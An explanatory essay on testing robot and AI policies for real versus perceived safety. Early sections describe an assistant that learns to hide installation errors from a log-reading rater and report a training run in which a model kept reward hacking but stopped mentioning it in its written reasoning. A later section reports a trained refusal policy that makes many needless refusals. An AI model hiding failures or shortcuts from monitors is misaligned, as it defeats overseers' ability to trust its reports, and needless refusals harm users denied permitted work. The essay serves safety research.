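| Slow around the corner | 8 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Fast around the corner | 5 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Long route in full view | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the trusting rater, the robot learns to go around the corner, and even a tiny bonus for speed makes it go fast. The rater then overestimates every run by 2.4 points. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy looks better than the truly best policy does and that raters overestimate it more. The term applies even if the robot has no intention to deceive.

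With the sceptical rater, the robot takes the long route on every delivery, giving up 2 points of true value to avoid her suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where raters underestimate a policy less than they would underestimate the best one, but the policy's true value is lower.

At least one of the two must occur whenever the best policy is not among those that look best. Write E⁺ for a policy's average overestimate and E⁻ for its average underestimate. Then

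$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Training selects a policy with a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for the selected policy. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a software assistant whose rater reads only a log. In one example, the assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation, and it learns to do so if the rater thinks a silent log rarely means a hidden failure. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can print a long record that the rater would prefer not to read. If she suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, it learns to print the record every time. In experiments with a simulated rater, the assistant switched from one behaviour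 to another almost exactly where the theory predicted.

A designer who knows what the rater assumes about the unseen corner can try to correct for it, but the rater's answers may not contain enough information. The trusting rater assumes an 80% chance that the robot takes the corner slowly. If a slow corner is worth 8 points and a fast one 5, she expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 points on average. If a slow corner is worth 5 and a fast one 17, she expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 17, which is also 7.4. She would make the same comparisons in both cases, although in the second she would want the robot to speed. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four simulated cases where standard training failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the answer.

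A more dependable remedy is to show raters more of what the robot does. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap feedback based on partial views with expensive feedback based on complete ones. The building manager could put a temporary camera at the corner and have raters watch both views for one run in twenty. A model that receives the robot's speed as an input could then learn from these runs how to score fast cornering, and apply that to the rest.

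### Training that acts on a model's written reasoning

Google observed a similar effect in a language model. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for *reward hacking*, taking a shortcut that raises the score without doing the task properly. If training also acts on the written reasoning, the model may learn to keep taking shortcuts but leave them out of its reasoning.

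Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements of this effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had acted on the model's reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

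If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, about 10%, so the 61% does not measure the fall in the number of shortcuts it discussed openly. The number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

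In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, though this is only one comparison between two runs. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the report, Google avoids using its reasoning monitors as a training signal so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

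The corridor robot could go wrong in the same way if the designer penalised it for every near miss it logged. It could lower the penalty by giving people more room, or by passing them where the logging sensor has a poor view.

### An accurate reward model can still select a bad policy

Better cameras do not remove every problem, because a learned reward can be accurate on average and badly wrong about rare behaviour. Suppose the designer trains a reward model on 10,000 recorded runs and the robot takes the blind corner fast in only ten of them. The model predicts 2 points for a fast corner when the true value, counting injuries, is −50. It is exactly right about everything else. Its average error is then

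$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} \times 52 = 0.052 \text{ points}$$

A test on new recordings from the same source would show about the same average error, and the designer would probably be satisfied with it. But if every other behaviour has a predicted reward below 2, training pushes the policy towards taking the corner fast. Once the robot does so on every run, the model's average error on the robot's behaviour is 52 points, a thousand times the error in the test.

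The general relation between the two errors is

$$\text{error}_{\pi} \;\le\; \max_{\tau}\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\text{data}}(\tau)} \times \text{error}_{\text{data}}$$

where P_π(τ) is how often the new policy produces rollout τ and P_data(τ) is how often τ appears in the data. In the example, the robot takes the corner fast a thousand times as often as in the recordings, and the average error grows by the full factor of a thousand. If a behaviour never appears in the recordings, the ratio has no upper limit and a low test error guarantees nothing about it.

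Two precautions follow from the formula. The designer can stop training from making any behaviour much more common than it was in the data. If training could make a behaviour at most 20 times as common, the error in this example could not exceed 1.04 points, but the robot would be slow to adopt good behaviour that was rare in the recordings. Alternatively, the designer can collect new ratings after each round of training, so that raters see the fast corner much more often.

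New ratings help only if the raters can see the corner. If they can't, they will rate the new runs as highly as the old ones, and the designer may think this confirms that the model is right. Recording too few fast corners and not showing them to raters both produce a policy whose predicted reward is too high, but the two problems need different remedies.

### What raters believe about the robot

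The software example and the blind corner both depend on what raters assume about things they have not seen, and this includes what a policy will do after a recording ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge a recorded action partly by how skilled they think the agent is. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

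For example, a clip might end as the robot squeezes past someone's elbow. A rater who thinks the robot is skilled sees three seconds saved, worth 3 points. Another rater thinks that a robot in that position will swerve into the person one time in ten, at a cost of 100 points. She values the same clip at 3 − 10 = −7 points. Dandekar and colleagues express this by changing the score in the Bradley–Terry model:

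$$u_A = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\, A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here π_belief is the policy that the rater imagines the agent will follow. The *advantage* A is how much better an action is than that policy's average behaviour in the same state. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and α sets how consistently the rater chooses the better clip.

One experiment tested whether beliefs affect preferences by showing people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the traffic rules and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

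Of 259 participants, 146 passed attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, this effect size means that a random person from the crash group would prefer cautious driving more than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time.

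Neither group differed reliably from people who saw no introductory video, so it is unclear which video caused the difference. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers is unknown. Even so, a promotional video at the start of a rating session could make raters more tolerant of close passes, and the designer would mistake the video's effect for information about the passes.

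Raters should still consider the agent's abilities. Driving along a cliff edge is a terrible choice for a clumsy robot, even if it is a good one for a precise robot. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally have in mind the best policy that training can produce from their answers, though that policy may be far from perfect. They tested this in a simulated grid with a goal worth 200 points, two cliff squares worth −200 and a penalty of 1 point per step. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated rater assumed a particular rate of random moves. The table gives the average return after training.

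| Random moves assumed by the rater | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption about the agent's clumsiness gave the best result in three of the four columns. A rater who assumed a clumsy agent was perfect taught it to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell off. But when the agent made only 10% of its moves at random, assuming perfection worked better than the correct assumption.

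Dandekar and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, including answers without random errors, misjudging one action by δ points can lower the trained policy's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a 1-point mistake could lower it by up to 100 points, because the robot may meet the same situation repeatedly.

They recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them recordings of the latest policy between rounds of training. Recordings from the corridor could mislead raters if the camera still missed the corner. A written note would give raters facts that recordings of normal runs don't contain, such as that the robot needs 28 centimetres to stop and that nobody has tested its scanner on people with crutches.

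### Posture and manner

A designer can also change how safe a robot seems with little or no change to the harm it could cause. *Safe Spot* tested this with two versions of Boston Dynamics' robot dog. The "dominant" version trotted on extended legs with its arm raised, while the "submissive" one crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and kept the same half-metre of padding around obstacles. Twenty-one people met each version 16 times, with half the encounters head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and half at a crossing.

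Participants rated the submissive robot safer than the dominant one, at 3.5 versus 3.2 out of 5. They read a lot into the robots' posture when explaining their ratings. One assumed that the lower robot was more cautious and would therefore detect people in time, although the researchers had changed mainly its gait and stance. Some found the taller robot's gaze intimidating, but they had mistaken its hand for a face. To another participant, the crouch made the robot seem less safe because it resembled an animal about to pounce.

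The risk may not have been exactly equal. One participant worried about hitting the taller robot with a swinging arm, which may have been more likely than hitting the crouching one. The robot could also have trotted and crawled at different speeds below the shared maximum. But neither possibility supports the inference that a crouching robot notices people sooner.

Some impressions were better founded. The 11 people who had already met the robot in person rated it slightly lower than the 10 who knew it only from photos and videos (3.3 versus 3.5). One participant felt less comfortable near it after it seemed to stumble, and another disliked that it sometimes stopped for people and sometimes kept walking. Stumbling and inconsistent stopping could signal a real hazard, so engineers should investigate them before trying to make the robot look friendlier.

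A signal is informative only if it varies with the danger. Suppose one pass in 100 is dangerous because the robot's scanner has missed the person. If the robot crouches on every pass, the chance of danger when she sees a crouch is still 1 in 100. If it crouches on 90% of the safe passes and 10% of the dangerous ones, the chance of danger when she sees a crouch is about 1 in 900, so she has good reason to relax.

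Training on ratings tends to destroy this connection if the policy controls the signal. People rate crouching passes more highly, so the policy learns to crouch on every pass. The nod in the virtual-reality study could become meaningless in the same way. A designer who wants a reliable signal can tie it to a measurement instead. For example, a light could turn green only when the scanner has detected the person ahead. The policy could then turn the light green only by bringing people into the scanner's view.

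### Polite refusals and explained shields

Refusing an order also affects people's impressions of a robot. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios in which a robot receives a risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. The robot either complied, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a trolley.

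On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Participants rated offering an alternative as the safest response and expressing concern as the most empathic. When the robot offers an alternative, the supervisor also learns what it cannot lift and how to move the crate anyway.

Every order in the study was risky, so refusing was always right. The results do not show how people react when a robot politely refuses a safe request, or whether they can tell such a refusal from a justified one. No robot refused without the courteous wording, so the study cannot show how much trust that wording added.

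These gaps matter because Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulation for training policies. In the simulation, a policy receives an order and a noisy estimate of its risk, and can comply, refuse in various ways, ask for clarification or suggest something else. The simulated user's trust changes according to

$$\text{trust}_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{trust}_t + \eta_{\text{safe}} I_{\text{safe}} - \eta_{\text{viol}} I_{\text{viol}} + \eta_{\text{expl}} I_{\text{expl}}$$

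Each I is 1 if its event occurred and 0 otherwise, where the events are a safe outcome, a safety violation and an explained refusal. The η's are the sizes of the resulting changes in trust, and λ is how quickly trust fades. The formula has no penalty for refusing a safe order, so a policy can gain trust by refusing one and explaining why.

In this simulation, two simple rules for refusing orders led to almost the same rate of harm but different levels of trust. One rule refused whenever the estimated risk was too high. The other took the user's mood and trust into account and chose between the two courteous styles. Harm followed 25.8% of risky orders under the first rule and 25.9% under the second, and both refused between 10 and 11 orders per episode. Average trust was 0.26 with the first rule and 0.42 with the second, so the manner of refusing apparently raised trust by more than half.

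A policy trained by reinforcement learning was much safer. Harm followed only 0.5% of risky orders, and its average trust was 0.98. But it refused 19.2 orders per episode, and 22% of its refusals were unjustified, compared with 9% for the plain rule, which means about four needless refusals per episode instead of one. Real users might lose patience with such a robot, which the simulated users could not do.

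Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained a policy with a simple shield that ruled out compliance when the risk was high. They write that the shield eliminates unsafe compliance, but harm still followed 1.3% of risky orders in normal tests and 8.3% in tests with unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates. In the same harder tests, a policy with a memory of earlier events caused more harm than the basic policy (11.4% against 9.9%) but earned more simulated trust (0.56 against 0.46). They conclude that safety and trust are "only loosely coupled".

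A robot with a shield can give explanations that people can check. Suppose the corridor robot stops and displays "Person within 1.2 metres". If the display takes its text directly from the rule and the measurement that triggered the shield, it shows what the robot detected and why it stopped. If nobody is there, the scanner has a fault that people can report. A policy that composed its own explanations and was rewarded for pleasing people could learn to give whichever explanation they liked best, whether or not it was accurate.

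Even accurate explanations can leave a false impression, because the robot gives them only when the shield acts. Someone who sees the robot stop and explain why fifty times a day learns that it detects people. When the scanner misses a person on crutches, the shield does nothing and the display stays blank. People who judge the scanner by the explanations will therefore overestimate it, because they see only its successes. A designer can correct this by also stating what the scanner is known to miss. How people respond to a shield's explanations over months of use is an open question.

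### When confidence makes people less careful

Whether an encounter ends in a collision depends on the person as well as the robot, so a change in how safe a robot seems can change how safe it is. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 200, and that people who keep an eye on the robot get out of the way 95% of the time when this happens. The chance of a collision per encounter is then

$$0.005 \times 0.05 = 0.00025$$

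or one in 4,000. The designer now gives the robot a friendly crouch. Staff stop watching it, and get out of the way only 70% of the time. The chance of a collision rises to 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.0015, or one in 667. The robot's software and sensors are as good as before, but it hits six times as many people. To undo the damage, engineers would have to improve the scanner until it missed only one person in 1,200.

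Researchers call this adjustment *risk compensation*, and it may explain why new drivers who have learned to handle skids crash more often. The robot-dog study gives some idea of how much people's own caution protects them. In head-on encounters, participants typically walked around the robot, which strayed less from its straight path than they did. At the crossing, participants reached the meeting point first in 81.5% of trials.

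Participants did not become measurably less careful with the submissive robot. They kept about the same minimum distance from both versions, and how soon they passed the robot and who crossed first did not differ reliably. A better rating therefore does not automatically lead to riskier behaviour. But the researchers had told participants not to collide with the robot, and each session lasted only about 40 minutes. Office staff who meet a robot every day for a year, without that instruction, might still grow careless.

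A safe robot that looks threatening can also cause injuries, because people may jump out of its way into a trolley or down a step. Lowering its posture could prevent these accidents, even though the robot was never going to hit anyone. Designers should aim for people to be about as careful as the robot's real limitations require, which sometimes means making it seem safer and sometimes less safe.

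A notice by the lifts could warn people that the robot with the faulty scanner may not see anyone who is crouching or on crutches. The notice would probably lower the robot's ratings, but if it made people as attentive as they were before, it would also cut collisions to a sixth of their current number.

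## Testing a trained policy on both kinds of safety

Somebody has to test the finished policy before the corridor robot starts work. Its training scores are poor evidence of safety, because training raised them by whatever means worked. The tester needs a count of collisions and new ratings of perceived safety, which require very different sample sizes.

### How many runs and how many raters

If the robot hits someone with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is

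$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes n test runs without an incident, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true probability of an incident per run is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of 300 incident-free runs, which support a limit of about 1%. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 incident-free runs.

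A common opinion is much easier to measure. If 80 of 100 raters call the robot's behaviour safe, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points.

| Sample size | Highest plausible collision rate after a clean record | Margin on a share of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 8 points |
| 400 | 0.75% | 4 points |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.4 points |

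A hundred ratings are enough to estimate perceived safety fairly well, but they provide almost no information about rare harm. If the robot hits someone on one run in 1,000 and each rater watches a different run, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 raters sees a collision.

The collision test can also fail good policies. A robot that collides on 0.02% of runs, one-fifth of the 0.1% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a collision. Planning about 4,750 runs and allowing one collision gives the same assurance, and this robot would pass 75% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of runs and allowed collisions before the test, because adding runs after an unlucky collision gives a bad policy extra chances to pass.

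When a test produces some collisions, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the collision rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few collisions as the test produced. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this bound over the usual margin of error, which is unreliable when the rate is near zero. With no collisions, for example, the usual formula gives a rate of 0% with a margin of 0, even after a single run.

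The tests covered four policies on each of three simulated tasks, with 10,000 runs per condition. A run counted as a failure if the policy broke its safety limit or did not finish the task, so a policy could not pass by giving up immediately. Only two of the 12 policies had a failure rate demonstrably below 5%. One of them, which drives a simple robot to targets, failed 2.9% of the time in normal conditions and 3.0% with random noise in its actions. When its observations were noisy too, it failed 68% of the time, so a failure bound from a noise-free simulator would have been far too low for a robot with a noisy sensor.

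### Runs that repeat the same test

These formulas also assume the runs are independent. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared equipment, shared operators or continuous operation can link robot trials. Suppose low sun blinds the scanner on some days, and the tester makes 100 clean runs on each of 30 days. For this hazard, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 tests, so up to 9.5% of days could still be dangerous.

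Simulated runs are cheaper, but any error in the simulator carries over into the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by repeating some real runs in simulation. Their estimate is

$$\text{average in simulation} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the paired runs}$$

For policies that handle objects, this saved 20–25% of the real trials needed for similar bounds.

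Pairing real runs with simulated copies helps less when harm is rare. If 100 real runs and their simulated copies all end without a collision, the real and simulated outcomes could still differ in up to 3% of cases. Running more simulations would not lower that figure. So a tester who wants to show a rate of 0.1% needs either thousands of real runs or good independent reasons to trust the simulator.

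### Calculating the chance of a collision

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability that a policy will ever reach a bad state, instead of relying on repeated runs. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start from a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Their program looks up the policy's probability of taking each action in the starting state, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for the added states until no new ones appear. The tool Storm then computes the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

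A corridor model with three states illustrates the calculation. The robot is facing a person, has got past them or has hit them. When it is facing someone, it waits with probability 0.9 and tries to squeeze past with probability 0.1. If it waits, half the time the person leaves and the robot gets past; otherwise it is still facing them. If it tries to squeeze past, it hits the person one time in 100. Each step that starts with the robot facing someone therefore ends in a collision with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, with the robot past the person with probability 0.549 and with it still facing them with probability 0.45.

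Let x be the chance that an encounter eventually ends in a collision. Either the robot hits the person now, or it stays where it is and faces the same chance again:

$$x = 0.001 + 0.45\,x, \qquad x = \frac{0.001}{0.55} \approx 0.0018$$

The risk per encounter is 0.18%, nearly twice the risk per step, because the robot gets another chance to squeeze past after each wait. This is just under the 0.2% limit used earlier to choose between policies.

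If the program checked only the robot's most likely action, waiting, it would report no risk. Gross and Spieker found an extreme case in a simplified version of the video game *Crazy Climber*. The probability of a collision was 0 when they assumed the policy always took its most likely action, and 1 when they used its actual action probabilities.

The calculation is exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. If squeezing past actually ends in a collision 2% of the time, the risk per encounter is 0.36%. If the tester knows only that the collision rate for squeezing past is between 0.5% and 2%, the risk per encounter is between 0.09% and 0.36%. Storm can work with such ranges, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

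The number of states is another obstacle. Gross and Spieker's method needs discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory. Their *Crazy Climber* check covered 40,960 states and took 22 minutes. A corridor 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, divided into ten-centimetre squares, has 4,000 positions for the robot and 4,000 for one person, or 16 million combinations before including speed. The tester would have to use a coarser model of the corridor and justify what it leaves out.

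Limiting this probability is also different from limiting expected cost. Suppose two policies are each run 10,000 times. One has ten collisions in a single run, and the other has one collision in each of ten runs. Their average costs are equal, but the second is ten times as likely to hit someone on a given run. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state because a limit on expected cost does not rule out unsafe events.

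Model checking can catch failures that don't show up in average scores. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write small networks to control a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met this requirement with probability 0. When the taxi only had to complete the two jobs, two other networks chose an optimal action in 39% of states and still succeeded with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

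The check covers only what the tester specifies. Of six networks that were certain to complete two jobs, two had no chance of completing a third. The original check could not reveal this because it stopped after the second job. Similarly, if a model of the corridor left out the door that opens outwards, it would give a precise collision probability that did not apply to the real corridor.

### A safety test with a learned cost

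Nobody can build a model like this for a chatbot, because nobody can list the states of a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) instead test a language model against a cost learned from human judgements. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF. It learns a reward from which of two answers people choose as more helpful, and a cost from which they choose as more harmful.

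HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest. During training, it uses a stricter cost constraint than necessary, so that the candidate is likely to pass the final test. The candidate then answers the reserved prompts, and the program computes an upper bound on its average cost:

$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the learned costs of the m answers, and t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the required confidence. If U is at or below the threshold, usually zero, the program accepts the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

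Suppose 400 answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. At 90% confidence, t is 1.28, so U is −0.5 + 1.28 × 4/20, or −0.24, and the model passes. With an average of −0.2, U would be 0.06. The program would reject the model because the true average might be above the threshold, even though the sample average is below it.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with their smallest model, allowing a 10% chance of accepting a model that broke the limit. All 30 candidates passed, and none broke the limit on a larger set of prompts. By the formula for clean records, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, just within the promised 10%. They also compared their method, HC-RLHF, with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, with one run at each. Both methods met the three looser thresholds, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest.

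In a separate comparison on 100 new prompts, the language model GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. The difference is borderline statistically significant.

The guarantee applies to the learned cost, not to harm itself. The proof shows that the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average learned cost exceeds the threshold, if the test average follows a normal distribution and users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. If raters overlooked some kind of harm, the learned cost would probably not reflect it, and a model that causes it could pass. The 30 trials cannot reveal such a gap, because Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost function to decide whether a model had failed.

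An average can also hide bad answers. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, and with enough answers the model passes. Very rare disasters may not appear in the test. In the comparison of thresholds, the researchers reserved 4,000 prompts. A disaster that follows one prompt in 10,000 would be absent from 67% of samples that size.

It is also unclear what a cost of zero means. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left out these terms and trained the cost only on comparisons, which don't determine where zero lies. If 1 were added to every cost, the costs would fit the comparisons equally well, but the model in the example would fail the test. Even with a meaningful zero point, the test would limit only the average predicted disapproval.

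### A few well-chosen questions

Another way to test a policy is to check what it would choose in a few revealing situations. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a policy ε-aligned with a person if, from every state, it earns at most ε less of that person's reward than the best possible policy.

Short tests can prove alignment only under strong assumptions. The robot must always act to maximise some reward, and both its reward and the person's must be weighted sums of the same known features. For example, the features could be the time taken and the number of close passes, with the robot's reward being −u per second and −v per close pass. In this building, avoiding a close pass never adds more than 8 seconds, and the person always wants the robot to avoid it.

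If the robot ranks an 8-second delay above a close pass, then v is greater than 8u. If it ranks a 20-second route above an equally roomy 30-second one, then u is greater than zero. These two answers determine how it will trade time against close passes anywhere in the building. Brown and colleagues found that two comparisons were also enough in a small grid world where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding water.

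The two answers would not be enough if the robot's reward also depended on something the tester had left out, such as battery use. A trained policy may also have no reward that a tester can query, so the tester can only observe its actions. Brown and colleagues show that observed actions can never prove exact alignment, because the robot may act differently the next time it is in the same state.

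They also built tests for a simulated driving task from people's preferences, without assuming that anyone could write down a reward. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Brown and colleagues left a full user study to future work, and the idea seems to have had little use on trained robots since. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reviews it, but tests its own navigation policy by measuring how far the robot's path strays from one a person demonstrated. In later slides, *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown still lists "unit tests for reward and policy alignment" as a research goal.

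Even a perfect test of this kind would compare the robot's reward with one person's. If that person does not know about the door, their rewards can match exactly and the robot can still hit someone who comes through it.

### New raters, standing where people will stand

The people who rated the robot during training should not be the ones who judge the final policy. The policy has adapted to their tastes, and perhaps to their blind spots. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, propose a measure of how much of an improvement is real. They would score an early and a late version of a policy with the scorer used in training, and again with a panel of scorers that played no part in it:

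$$\text{share of the gain that transfers} = \frac{\text{gain according to the new panel}}{\text{gain according to the training scorer}}$$

The measure is meant for automatic scorers, but it also works for human raters. If the share of "safe" ratings rose from 50% to 80% among the original raters and from 50% to 65% among new ones, only half of the gain transferred.

The new raters should encounter the robot in the corridor, because viewpoint affects how disturbing people find it. The robot has to pass the collision test first, so that nobody stands in front of it before it has been shown to stop. If it has not passed, raters can judge it from the same position in virtual reality.

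An average over all raters can hide a group that feels unsafe. If 78 of 90 people who walk unaided call the robot safe but only 2 of 10 people on crutches do, the overall share is still 80%. For groups this small, the tester should use the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to sets of ten robot trials. The interval for the true share is 78% to 92% for people who walk unaided and 6% to 51% for people on crutches. Ten people on crutches are enough to show that the groups differ, but too few to estimate that group's share precisely.

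The tester should therefore recruit enough people from each group, even if a group makes up only 2% of the building's staff. With 100 raters per group, each share has a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. If the manager also wants one figure for the whole building, the tester can weight each group by its real size. If a person gives several ratings, the tester should first average them, because they do not count as separate raters.

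Showing that one policy feels safer than another can take hundreds of people. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The same calculation applies when separate groups rate each policy and the percentages who call it "safe" are compared. Having each person interact with the robot under both policies, in random order and without knowing which is which, usually reduces the number of people needed.

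### Both tests for the corridor robot

Suppose the building manager wants 95% confidence that the robot hits someone in at most 0.2% of encounters, both for people on crutches and for everyone else. For perceived safety, the 95% confidence interval for the share of raters who call the robot safe must have a lower end of at least 70% in every group. With 100 raters in a group, 80 "safe" ratings are enough, because the Wilson interval then runs from 71% to 87%.

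The tester can use soft dummies that step out, crouch or move on crutches, so that collisions hurt nobody. The tester needs 1,500 collision-free runs for each group. The robot from the earlier example hits 5% of the people on crutches and nobody else. If the tester mixed the groups in their real proportions, that robot would have a 22% chance of completing 1,500 runs without a collision.

| | Every group finds it safe | Some group finds it unsafe |
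|---|---|---|
| **Meets the limit on harm** | Start using it, and keep recording collisions and complaints | Look for a hazard that the test missed, then deal with discomfort |
| **Does not meet the limit** | Keep it out of the corridor, whatever the ratings | Repair the danger before changing how the robot looks |

If the robot passes both tests, it can start work, and its daily use adds to the evidence. After 10,000 independent deliveries without a collision, the highest plausible collision rate is 0.03%. The manager should repeat the ratings after a few months, when people have got used to the robot, and check whether they have become careless around it. The manager should also repeat both tests whenever the robot gets new software or a new sensor.

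If people find the robot safe but it fails the collision test, their approval is no reason to use it, and overtrust adds to the danger. If the robot is already in use, the manager should withdraw it and explain why. After a single collision in 1,500 runs, collision rates of up to 0.32% remain plausible, although the result does not prove that the rate is above 0.2%. The designer should find out what caused the collision before planning another test.

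When the robot fails both tests, raters' complaints may help locate the fault. If raters object to how the robot behaves at the blind corner and it also hit dummies there, the raters have probably noticed the real problem. Slowing the robot at the corner may then improve both results, whereas making it crouch or nod might stop the complaints without preventing the collisions.

Any repair produces a new policy, so the old clean runs no longer count. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass. If a designer submits ten different policies that each collide on 0.2% of runs, each has a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 40% chance that at least one does. A designer who expects to make ten attempts can limit the chance of wrongly passing to 0.5% per attempt instead of 5%, which raises the number of clean runs required from 1,500 to about 2,650.

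The remaining case is a robot that meets the limit on harm but makes people feel unsafe. Their complaints may point to a real hazard, because the collision test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. One complaint is enough to start a search for a hazard if the person names something an engineer can check, such as the door that opens outwards. Vague complaints also justify a search if they cluster in one place or in one group, such as people on crutches. Suppose the robot makes 5% of its passes near the door, but 6 of 20 complaints concern that spot. If complaints were equally likely to come from any pass, the chance of six or more there would be about 1 in 3,000.

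The engineer can then count how often the door opens as the robot passes, and test the robot at that door with a dummy. Simulation can help identify dangerous conditions. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a method that concentrates tests near conditions where a policy succeeds about half the time. The share of failures in these tests is not the robot's collision rate, because the method deliberately looks for difficult conditions.

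Suppose the door opens on one pass in 500, and half the time it does, the robot cannot stop in time. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the 0.18% from the three-state model, so the true risk is about 0.28% and the robot no longer meets its limit. The 1,500 clean runs did not reveal the hazard because the tester made them in the evening, when nobody used the door. The engineer should add the door to the model and the test plan, and make the robot slow down there.

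If the search finds nothing, the manager can treat the complaints as discomfort and have the robot give people more room, drive more slowly or take another route. The robot then has to pass the collision test again, because moving away from people on one side may bring it too close to people on the other.
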